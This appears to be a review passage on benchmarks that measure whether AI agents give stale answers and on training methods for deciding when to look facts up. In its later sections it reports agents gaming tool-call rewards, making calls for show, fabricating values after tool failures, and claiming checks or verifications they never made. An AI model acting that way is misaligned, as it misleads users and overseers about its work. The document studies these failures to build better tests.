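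LiveBrowseComp will also age. Its low closed-book scores come from models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *FinCutBench* put the end of GPT-6 Astra's financial knowledge at June 2026, three months after the film in the sample question came out. Newer models may still not know many of the answers, because LiveBrowseComp's builders removed widely reported events, but each generation will probably know more of them unless someone replaces the questions.

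## Tests whose correct answers change

A test can penalise an outdated answer only if its answer key is newer than the agent's information. Test builders keep their answer keys current by re-checking old questions, issuing new ones, recomputing answers from a database, or comparing successive versions of Wikipedia. These tests catch some stale answers, but most use questions directly about the fact that changed, and few record how many lookups the agent made.

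### Re-checking a fixed list of questions

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a list of 600 questions whose answers people keep re-checking. At release, it had 150 questions of each of four types.

| Type | How often the answer changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Almost never | Which breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping |
| Slow-changing | Over several years | How many vehicle models Tesla offers |
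| Fast-changing | Within a year or less | Brad Pitt's most recent film as an actor |
| False-premise | The question itself contains an error | The round in which Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he wasn't allowed to play |

Each FreshQA question has a date for its next review. Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, so the test doesn't cover things like flight times or stock levels.

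Graders can apply a relaxed standard, which requires only that the main answer is correct, or a strict one, which also fails a response for any false or outdated detail. The strict standard can therefore catch stale information that the question didn't ask about.

In April 2023, the best scores without web access were 32.0% on the strict standard and 46.4% on the relaxed one. GPT-4 correctly answered at most 15% of the questions about fast-changing or recent facts and declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing ones. Adding Google results to its prompt raised its overall score by 49.0 points on the strict standard and 32.6 on the relaxed one.

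Newer models do much better from memory. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) reports that on FreshQA, without internet access, GPT-5.2 scored 72.2% overall and 47.4% on the fast-changing questions, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% and 46.8%. Zhang and colleagues argue that many of the answers change slowly and predictably. Some answers also change back. In 2023, a model trained in 2021 could have correctly named *Succession* as the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama, because the series had also won in 2020. Accuracy scores don't show whether a model's errors were stale answers, invented answers or refusals.

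### Issuing new questions

Other tests replace their questions instead of updating the answers. *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) posted about 30 multiple-choice questions every Saturday, taken from the news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. Developers had to submit their system's answers before the next set came out.

On the 1,470 questions from the first year, GPT-3 scored 44.9% from memory and 66.5% with Google search. With a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, it scored 43.9%, no better than from memory. Kasai and colleagues also found that GPT-3 tended to give outdated answers when its search results didn't contain the current answer.

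LiveNewsBench writes its questions automatically. It takes major events from Wikipedia's archive of current events and finds reports on them from about 100 news outlets. GPT-5.1 then writes questions that need more than one report to answer. A person reviewed part of the test set until 200 questions remained, rejecting about 15% of those that had passed the automatic checks. The first release cost about $700 to build.

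On those 200 questions, about events in November and December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 21.5% without search and 74.0% with up to five searches and five page visits. DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning on, went from 10.0% to 84.5%.

Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) gives results for newer models. Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, ran 1,329 LiveNewsBench questions (1,129 of them distinct) in August 2026. The table shows accuracy without search and with You.com's search.

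| Model | No search | With search | Cost per question with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7% | 84.8% | 4.2 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.1% | 80.7% | 1.6 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.7% | 79.2% | 7.5 cents |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.8% | 79.2% | 4.6 cents |

These gains show that search supplies facts the models never learned. They don't show whether the models would replace a fact they had learned, because LiveNewsBench's builders told GPT-5.1 to avoid questions whose answers might change. Some may have been included anyway. Disaster questions had the lowest accuracy with search, 74.6%, and Braintrust notes that they often concern casualty figures that changed as the story developed. Zhang and colleagues are working on an extension for questions with changing answers.

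In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 five-option multiple-choice questions based on the same day's BBC reporting. With search, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, and GPT-4o mini lowest, at 69.0%. In a comparison with search turned off, scores fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Guessing would give 20%.

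Suzgun and colleagues also altered a detail in some questions to create a false premise, like FreshQA's fourth type. Models that scored 88% to 96% on sound questions scored only 19% to 70% on the altered ones. A user with outdated information can also ask a question with a false premise, such as what a former minister plans to do next in office.

### Recomputing answers from a database

Re-checking answers by hand is slow, so *PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) attaches a database query to each of its 6,172 questions. One question asks which team Cristiano Ronaldo currently plays for. Its query looks up Ronaldo in Wikidata, finds the teams listed for him and returns the latest. Running the query again after a transfer updates the answer key. Harder questions add a step, such as asking for that team's head coach.

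Meem and colleagues published one answer key for December 2021 and another for December 2023. A grader can use both to identify stale answers, which match the old key but not the new one.

In the original results, GPT-3.5 got 11.7% of single-step questions right from memory and 15.5% with web search, graded against the 2023 key. Graded against the 2021 key, the version with search scored 14.8%. Meem and colleagues point out that some answers hadn't changed between the two dates. A test for stale answers therefore has to report changed questions separately, because outdated information still gives the right answer to unchanged ones.

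Wikidata can also lag behind events. If Ronaldo changes teams on Monday and volunteers update his entry on Thursday, an agent that finds the new team on Tuesday is marked wrong.

*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) pairs each question with a short program that works out which date a word like "yesterday" refers to, opens the original website and extracts the answer. Researchers run the program at the time of the test, so this method suits facts that change every day, which FreshQA's human reviewers couldn't keep up with.

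### Comparing versions of Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps its old versions, so software can compare two of them and write questions about the differences. *Carpe Diem* (2023) built EvolvingQA this way from monthly copies from February to August 2023, to test both updated and outdated knowledge. Phukan and colleagues list GrowOVER, EvoWiki and DynaQuest as tests built in a similar way.

*EvoWiki* (2024) sorts facts by what happened to them after a model's knowledge cutoff:

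- **Stable** facts did not change (3,819 items).
- **Evolved** facts existed before the cutoff and have changed since (3,491 items).
- **Uncharted** facts are new since the cutoff (2,954 items).

An agent answering from training memory can give a stale answer only about evolved facts, which have changed since training. LiveNewsBench, like LiveBrowseComp, mostly tests uncharted facts, which the training data didn't cover. Stable facts are a useful control for measuring how often an agent searches for something it already knows correctly.

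Researchers can move EvoWiki's dividing date to match each model's cutoff. But a difference between two versions of a page may reflect the correction of an old mistake rather than a change in the world, and an agent's live source may already have been right before the correction.

### Live tests that stop being live

All these tests need someone to keep updating them. *OKBench* (2025) notes that StreamingQA, which covers 14 years of news, has not been updated since it was published.

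FreshQA had frequent updates for at least 14 months. A copy of its project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 54 versions between February 26, 2024 and May 6, 2025. The longest gap between versions was almost seven weeks. The copy is too old to show whether the updates continued. Gaps matter most for the fast-changing questions. An answer that changes once a year on average has a 12% chance of having changed after seven weeks and a 78% chance after 18 months.

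Stanford AIMS Lab's entry for *RealTime QA* in a database of test results lists 7,877 items and marks the test as saturated, which usually means the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

LiveNewsBench promised new questions every quarter, but the newest events in Braintrust's August 2026 run were from December 2025. Braintrust used one fixed version of the dataset, so its run doesn't show whether newer questions existed. Across the four models in the run, the benefit of search fell by 8.2 points for every three months older the events were. Without search, GPT-5.6 Terra answered 64% of questions about May 2025 correctly and 34% of those about December 2025, because it had learned more about the older events.

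Braintrust suggests letting GPT answer older, low-impact questions without search, and searching only when the model's confidence is low. This works for past events whose details are settled, but not for facts that can still change, such as who runs a company.

PAT-Questions depends less on its builders for updates. They promised quarterly updates too, but they also released the code, so other researchers can rerun the queries as long as Wikidata's structure stays the same.

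### What these tests miss

Questions in these tests often contain wording that suggests a fact may have changed. FreshQA has a question about the "most recent" film, and PAT-Questions adds "currently" to its questions, a word that can itself prompt a search. LiveNewsBench questions often mention a 2025 event, and in Braintrust's run the models skipped searching in fewer than 1% of attempts. In BlindToChange, where the request never mentions the change, Claude Opus 4.7 skipped searching in up to 68% of attempts. The models and prompts differed, so the wording may not explain the whole difference in these rates.

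Most of these tests also leave out cost, so they can't show whether a cheaper agent gives more stale answers. LiveNewsBench is an exception because it counts searches. GPT-4.1 averaged 1.7 searches per question and scored 72.5%, while GPT-5.2 averaged 2.9 and scored 74.0%. A developer who used these scores to judge whether extra searches are worth their price could undervalue them, because the answers are meant to stay fixed and the comparison includes no cases where an extra search would have caught a change.

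Finally, the tests described so far usually ask each question once, and the correct answers change between releases of the test but not while the agent is working. An agent that reuses a three-hour-old tool result, or a scaffold that returns a cached page, would therefore rarely lose points.

### Tests that change the source

A few newer tests change facts between or during tasks. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ReScopeBench, which has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications. An agent works through a series of tasks in each application and can save notes for later ones. At 26 points, something changes without notice. For example, a delivery directory might move while the delivery policy stays the same. Lookups and actions are limited, so the agent can't rediscover everything each time.

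Saved notes helped a great deal until something changed. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 74.0 out of 100 with its notes and 24.8 when the researchers cleared them after each task. On the first task affected by each change, it scored only 39.1 with notes. Gemini 3.8 Flash's corresponding scores were 72.5, 25.7 and 40.5. After that first task, no model had correctly recorded more than 38% of the new information.

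Outdated notes probably explain part of the drop, but the affected tasks may also have been harder. Huang and colleagues' comparison runs include the same changes, so they don't show how an agent would have done on those tasks if nothing had changed.

In Liu and colleagues' ConcordBench, a file changes just after the agent reads it. As a control, they also ran the questions with unaltered files, and they reported correct answers, steps and tokens together. When the files changed without notice, Claude Sonnet 5 got half the questions wrong and used about twice as many tokens as when nothing changed. It may have used more tokens because the altered text conflicted with other documents, which led it to read more.

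ConcordBench could mark a model correct even if the model didn't reread the file. The altered text is false, but the restored text contains the real-world fact from the original question, so the model could answer from training memory.

*EnvOS* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer by making a harmless change between when an agent checks something and when it acts, sometimes without a message. The paper describes STT-Arena as the closest earlier design and reports that acting on an outdated state was one of the main failures there. STT-Arena compares changing and unchanging environments only in aggregate, which makes it harder to attribute a particular failure to a change.

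### A specification for catching the shortcut

A test for the shortcut could combine ConcordBench's control with ReScopeBench's repeated tasks and charge for every lookup. Suppose it simulates a supplier with invented products, so that no model can remember the answers. Each trial would run as follows:

1. A user asks the agent to order the cheapest pump that can fill a 500-litre tank in an hour. The agent looks up the prices and capacities of three pumps and orders pump A.
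2. The simulated clock moves forward three days, and the scaffold shows the new date. In half of the trials, the test raises A's price so that pump B is now cheapest. In the other half, it changes nothing. The agent receives no notice either way.
3. The user makes the same request again, in the same words and without "current" or "latest".
4. The grader records whether the agent orders the right pump, the previously cheapest one, or something else. It also adds up the cost of every model call and lookup.

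The agent sees the same text in both versions until it checks a price, so on average it skips the check equally often in both. Skipping is harmless if the price hasn't changed, but otherwise the agent places an order based on an old price. Capacities never change in this test, so rechecking them counts as waste.

Suppose two agents always read prices correctly, spend 4 cents on the second task and pay another 2 cents if they recheck the prices.

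| Result on the second task | Agent that rechecks 20% of the time | Agent that rechecks 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, price unchanged | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy, price changed | 20% | 90% |
| Stale-answer rate | 80% | 10% |
| Average cost | 4.4 cents | 5.8 cents |

A fixed test would contain only the unchanged version, where the first agent looks as accurate as the second and costs 24% less. If a stale order costs the user $5, the second agent is the better choice when prices have changed in more than 0.4% of tasks.

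The test should also record which requests reach the supplier, because a wrong order can have several causes:

| Did the agent request the price again? | Did the request reach the supplier? | Likely cause of a stale order |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model reused the old result |
| Yes | No | A cache returned the old result |
| Yes | Yes | The model received the new price but didn't use it |

Researchers could then change one setting at a time to find out why an agent skips checks. If it rechecks less when lookups cost more, it is skipping checks partly to save money. If hiding the date makes no difference, the agent probably wasn't considering how much time had passed. If stale orders disappear when the cache is off, the scaffold caused them. An agent that learned to avoid tool calls in training might not respond to a displayed price, so testing that explanation would still require comparing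 differently trained copies of one model.

The number of changed trials matters more than the total. A measured stale-answer rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points with 200 changed trials, but about 15 points with 26, the number of changes in ReScopeBench. Varying the products and the length of the gap would make it harder for developers to train an agent to recognise the test.

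A test can't use invented products to check whether an agent relies on outdated training memory. For that part, it would need real facts that changed after the model's cutoff, matched with similar facts that didn't, like EvoWiki's evolved and stable groups. The requests couldn't mention the change, as in BlindToChange, and the results would have to include the cost of each answer.

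## Getting agents to check when it matters

Rewarding an agent for making tool calls is the simplest way to make it look things up more often. This reliably produces more calls, but many are useless. In the ProMMSearchAgent experiments, rewarding any tool call made the agent less accurate than rewarding only correct answers.

### Rewarding calls

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions that need a chain of two to six calls. In a typical chain, the model finds a compound's database number and then uses it to look up the compound's weight. Each question came with a reference list of the right calls. One version of the reward was recall, the share of those calls that the model made, with no penalty for any others.

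The model learned to make 98% of the required calls, but it averaged 18.3 calls per question when only 3.15 were needed. About half of its calls went to a tool it had already used. In 97% of runs, it reached its call limit without giving an answer.

Dariani and colleagues fixed this by also rewarding precision, the share of the agent's calls that were on the list. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

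F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

If a question needs three calls, an agent scores 1 for making only those three and 0.29 for making 18 calls that include them. With rewards like this, the model averaged about 3.1 calls and always finished.

Rewarding agents for making the right tool calls requires a list of those calls. A list written for a fixed task would rarely include a second check of a flight's status, and the F1 reward that Dariani and colleagues preferred penalizes repeated calls. Their lists also went out of date. Ten of the 55 tools query live services, and the researchers dropped 57 of 1,623 training questions because the stored results no longer matched what the tools returned.

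### Calls made for show

An agent can also make a sensible number of tool calls but ignore the results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking. The agent earns its reward by formatting its calls properly and answering correctly, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. An ignored call costs as much as a real check and still appears in the session record as a lookup.

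To expose the problem, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of search results with the word "content". DeepResearcher, an agent trained only on format and correct answers, carried on as if it had found the information. Ma and colleagues call this behaviour consistent but give one example and no rate. When they trained DeepResearcher with more tools, it sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the tool that opens pages.

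Their own method, Proof-of-Use, averages three rewards:

- **Citation.** Each retrieved passage has an identifier. After every call, the model has to state whether the results helped and, if so, cite the passages. A valid statement scores +1 and an invalid one −1.
- **Sensitivity.** The training software swaps the cited passages for unrelated text and measures how far the model's probability of answering "helpful" drops. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7, and no fall earns nothing. If the model had found the results unhelpful, the software inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise.
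- **Answer.** Early in training, this is mostly a judge model's score for how well the cited passages support the answer. As the agent improves, the weight shifts to whether the answer is correct.

Ma and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way with the version of DeepResearcher with the same general search tools. The Proof-of-Use model was more accurate on all seven question sets, by 4.2 to 10.6 percentage points according to a judge model. When it received the blanked results, it marked the call as unhelpful and tried another tool.

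The method rewards using evidence, regardless of its age. A page from 2019 that supports a 2019 answer earns full credit for citation and support, and all seven question sets have fixed answer keys. An agent that answers from memory gets no credit for either, so the reward also favours looking up settled facts. CARE-PO also rewards evidence, but it limits these unnecessary lookups with a call budget.

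### Estimating how fast an answer changes

An agent that checks selectively tries to look things up only when doing so is likely to matter. One approach is to predict from the question whether its answer will change.

In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) built EverGreenQA to test whether models can tell which questions have answers that change. The dataset has 4,757 questions in seven languages, most of them real queries to a chat assistant. Linguists labelled each question "evergreen" if its answer stays the same and "mutable" if it changes. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict these labels, and it achieved a weighted F1 score of 0.906. The best of 12 general language models, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.875 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.807, while random guessing would score 0.637.

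These labels also predicted when GPT-4o searched. On 400 questions, half of them mutable, the linguists' labels and the classifier's predictions each had a correlation of at least 0.66 with whether it searched, while no measure of a model's uncertainty exceeded 0.36. GPT-4o therefore seems to have distinguished time-sensitive questions from others to some degree, at least when the question was directly about the changing fact.

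The classifier was twice as likely to call a stable fact changeable as to call a changeable fact stable, which wastes searches but is the safer mistake. Some errors are hard to avoid from the question alone. For example, an actor's list of films is settled if the actor is dead but may grow if the actor is alive, so the classifier would need up-to-date information about whether the actor is alive to decide whether a search is needed.

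*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts questions into 12 classes by how often their answers change, from "within an hour" to "never". These classes can separate an hourly change from one that comes every decade, which two labels can't do. The paper's dataset, RecencyQA, has 4,031 questions. Llama 3.3 70B labelled each question 13 times, and the dataset uses the most common label. In a sample of 240 questions, human judgments matched these labels 76% of the time.

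Even the most accurate of the six models tested, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class for only 52% of questions when its prompt included examples, though it came within one class for 79%. Rough estimates can still be useful when a stale answer costs far more than a lookup. In the supplier example, a price that changes every 30 days has a break-even age of 86 minutes. An agent that wrongly estimated that the price changes once a year would wait 17.5 hours before rechecking, so it would still recheck a three-day-old price.

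How often an answer changes can depend on context. The leader of the Olympic medal table may change within hours during the Games and not at all between them. RecencyQA marks 1,121 questions as depending on context in this way. When two contexts for the same question called for different classes, Gemma chose the correct class about 47% of the time in one and 45% in the other, but was correct in both for only 14.8% of questions. If its two answers were independent, both would be correct about 21% of the time, so the model probably tended to stick to one class whatever the context.

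Another approach estimates how reliable the agent's current answer is. In *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, Sun, Wu and Mao (2026) use 50,000 sample cases to convert a model's uncertainty about its words into an expected accuracy. Training gives the agent a larger reward for skipping a search when the expected accuracy is high, and for searching when the retrieved passages raise it. The trained agent searched 20.9% less than HiPRAG, an earlier method, on simple questions and 6.6% more on questions that needed several linked facts. Its accuracy across seven question sets was 69.3%, compared with 67.2% for HiPRAG.

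All seven used fixed questions and a shared index of Wikipedia. Like FLARE, this method would treat confidence in an outdated fact as a reason not to search. If a search did find the new fact, the conflict with memory could make the model less certain, and the reward would then penalise that search.

### Weighing the harm as well

A fact can be unsafe to assume even if it rarely changes. Phukan and colleagues argued that an agent should also weigh how much its answer depends on the fact. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an artist has died, and the user is about to pay a nonrefundable $5,000 deposit. The expected loss is $100, enough to pay for over 1,300 searches at 7.5 cents each.

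This adds one factor to the earlier break-even rule. A check is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the fact has changed and d is the chance that such a change would spoil the answer. L and c are still the loss and the cost of a lookup.

Suppose an agent plans a day trip to a museum using training knowledge that is ten months old. The museum closes for a long period once in 20 years on average, the train timetable changes every six months, and the menu at the museum café changes every month. These figures are invented for illustration.

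| Assumption | Chance it has changed | Chance a change spoils that part of the plan | Loss if it does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is open | 4.1% | 100% | $600 | $24.49 |
| The 9:12 train still runs | 81% | 25% | $40 | $8.11 |
| The café serves onion soup | Almost 100% | 5% | $1 | 5 cents |

The soup changes most often and the museum least often, but the order reverses when they are ranked by expected loss. An agent with one search left should use it on the museum. At 7.5 cents a search, the soup isn't worth checking. Two searches on GPT-6.2 Astra would add about 15 cents to the cost of the plan and address $32.60 of expected loss.

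An agent would have to guess all these numbers, but here its guesses could be far off without changing the decision. The museum check would still be worth doing if the agent had overestimated the expected loss by a factor of 300.

Noticing the assumptions is the harder step. The questions in EverGreenQA and RecencyQA are about the changing fact itself, whereas the traveller asks for a day out and never mentions closures. A developer could have the agent draft its plan, list what must be true for the plan to work, and then rank that list. For the commission in Phukan and colleagues' test, the list would have included "Hockney is alive", but an agent could still fail to list a drought at a safari park.

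### Dates and warnings on results

The scaffold can label each retrieved result with the time of retrieval or, for a cached copy, the time when the source supplied it. Timestamps alone helped little in the TicToc test before preference training, but Su and colleagues got good results from a note saying that an appointment's date had passed. A scaffold should therefore state both the date and what it implies.

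A study of failed tools supports the same conclusion. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as account balances and stock levels, but every tool call returned an unusable result. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it asserted a value the result couldn't support or gave a false reason for withholding one.

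The model was never dishonest under the study's main prompt when the tool returned the status "error". When the status was "ok" but the content was unusable, the rate of dishonesty varied by fault. It reached 45.3% for values the tool had blacked out and was 18.6% for outdated or expired results.

Sethi and colleagues then required the model to write a status line before its answer, saying whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED. Across all 688 requests in the main analysis, dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to report failure, left the rate at 6.54%. With the standard prompt of CrewAI, a widely used agent framework, the status line reduced dishonest responses from 28.29% to 6.09%.

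The instruction for the status line listed errors, blanks and unreadable text, but not old data. Even so, 0.87% is only six responses, so at most six of the 86 requests with outdated or expired results went wrong, compared with 16 before. None of the results given to the model in the test were usable, so the test can't show how often the line would lead a model to reject a good one.

A scaffold could apply this finding by changing a result's status from "ok" to "expired" once the result passes its break-even age. Sethi and colleagues suggest making hidden failures explicit in this way, but they didn't test it.

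*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) also found that agents overclaimed much less when tool results included their limits. The experiment used 40 pairs of texts, one with the limits and one without. Statements about provenance, meaning where information came from, were the exception, so a note that a page came from a cache may not reduce overclaiming as much.

### Claims to have checked

Users also need to know how old the information is. In an answer about the day trip, the agent could say that it checked the museum's website at 2:05 today, but that the train time comes from memory and may be ten months old. The traveller would then know to confirm the train time before leaving.

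Such labels are useful only if they are true, and agents sometimes report checks they never made. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined records of 13 older models using simulated tools. In one set of runs, the share in which agents reported tool results without having run any tool ranged from 0% to 42.5%, depending on the model.

Much of this came from the scaffold. In that set, 469 runs by the commercial models had no tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer together, and the scaffold accepted the answer without running the request. One model called tools in 61% of runs with this scaffold and 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. The rates therefore don't show how often these models would invent a check in other setups.

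Ordinary scoring by simple text matching did not reveal the problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% because its answers mentioned the right city or event. When Gurram scored the same runs by whether the model had called the right tools and reported their results, the model scored 5.6%.

Evidence on newer models is mixed and mostly anecdotal. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the model editing a research draft to present an equation as computed and verified when it hadn't done the work. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Anthropic's Fable 5 stated three unsupported claims as confidently as the accurate figures alongside them. The model admitted inventing the claims only after the user challenged it.

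Other reports are more encouraging. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest about Claude Mythos Preview, reports that when earlier models lacked a tool, they often made up calls to it and the results, whereas this model said it lacked the tool. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 used an optional checking tool and answered correctly in all 144 test conversations. The task was artificial and the prompt invited the model to check, so this is weak evidence that it would check unprompted.

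Asking an agent afterwards whether it checked is a poor safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute found that asking models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious did not reliably detect cheating. The scaffold's log is better evidence. A developer could have the scaffold add the "checked" label only when the log contains a successful call that reached the source after the user's request.

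A log can prove that a call happened but not that the agent used the result. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that common format checks don't even confirm that a call took place. Gurram tried a stricter rule that blocked any answer containing a number absent from the tool results. Only 24% of the blocked answers were wrong by the study's rougher scoring, partly because list numbering and parts of dates also triggered the rule. A scaffold could combine the log with Proof-of-Use's citations, so that each "checked" label points to a specific passage and its date.

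### Updating the model more often

Developers could also update a model's weights to keep its training memory fresher. Pletenev and colleagues point out that retraining or editing a model takes too much computing to do daily or hourly. Some editing methods need less computing, but they handle large numbers of changes poorly and can introduce false facts.

Even frequent model updates would leave many errors. By the crawler formula, a model updated perfectly every week would still be out of date 11% of the time on a price that changes every 30 days on average. Real updates would do worse, because new training data contains many old pages. Updates do work well for facts that change every few years, and they would help with assumptions the agent never flags for checking.

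### Choosing between the remedies

The remedies differ in what they cost and in which stores of old information they cover. Each can also lead to a new shortcut.

| Remedy | Main cost | Stores covered | New shortcut it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for tool calls | Many extra calls | Training memory, earlier results | Calls that add nothing |
| Reward for using evidence | More complex training, extra lookups | Mainly training memory | Citing an old page that supports the answer |
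| Checks chosen by change rate and harm | An estimate for each assumption, plus the chosen lookups | Training memory, earlier results | Treating a risky assumption as stable or harmless |
| Dates and "expired" warnings | A few tokens per result | Earlier results, caches | Putting a new date on an old copy |
| "Checked" and "remembered" labels | A few tokens per answer, plus logging | All three, but only by warning the user | Claiming a check, or labelling everything "may be out of date" |
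| More frequent weight updates | Repeated training | Training memory | Skipping lookups because memory seems fresh |

Dates and log-based labels are the easiest place to start, because a developer can add them without retraining the model. They can't correct a wrong fact the model learned in training, so the agent still needs a way to choose what to look up. For a few known cases, such as flight status, a fixed rule that forces a fresh call is simpler than estimating when to check, but the call has to bypass the cache.
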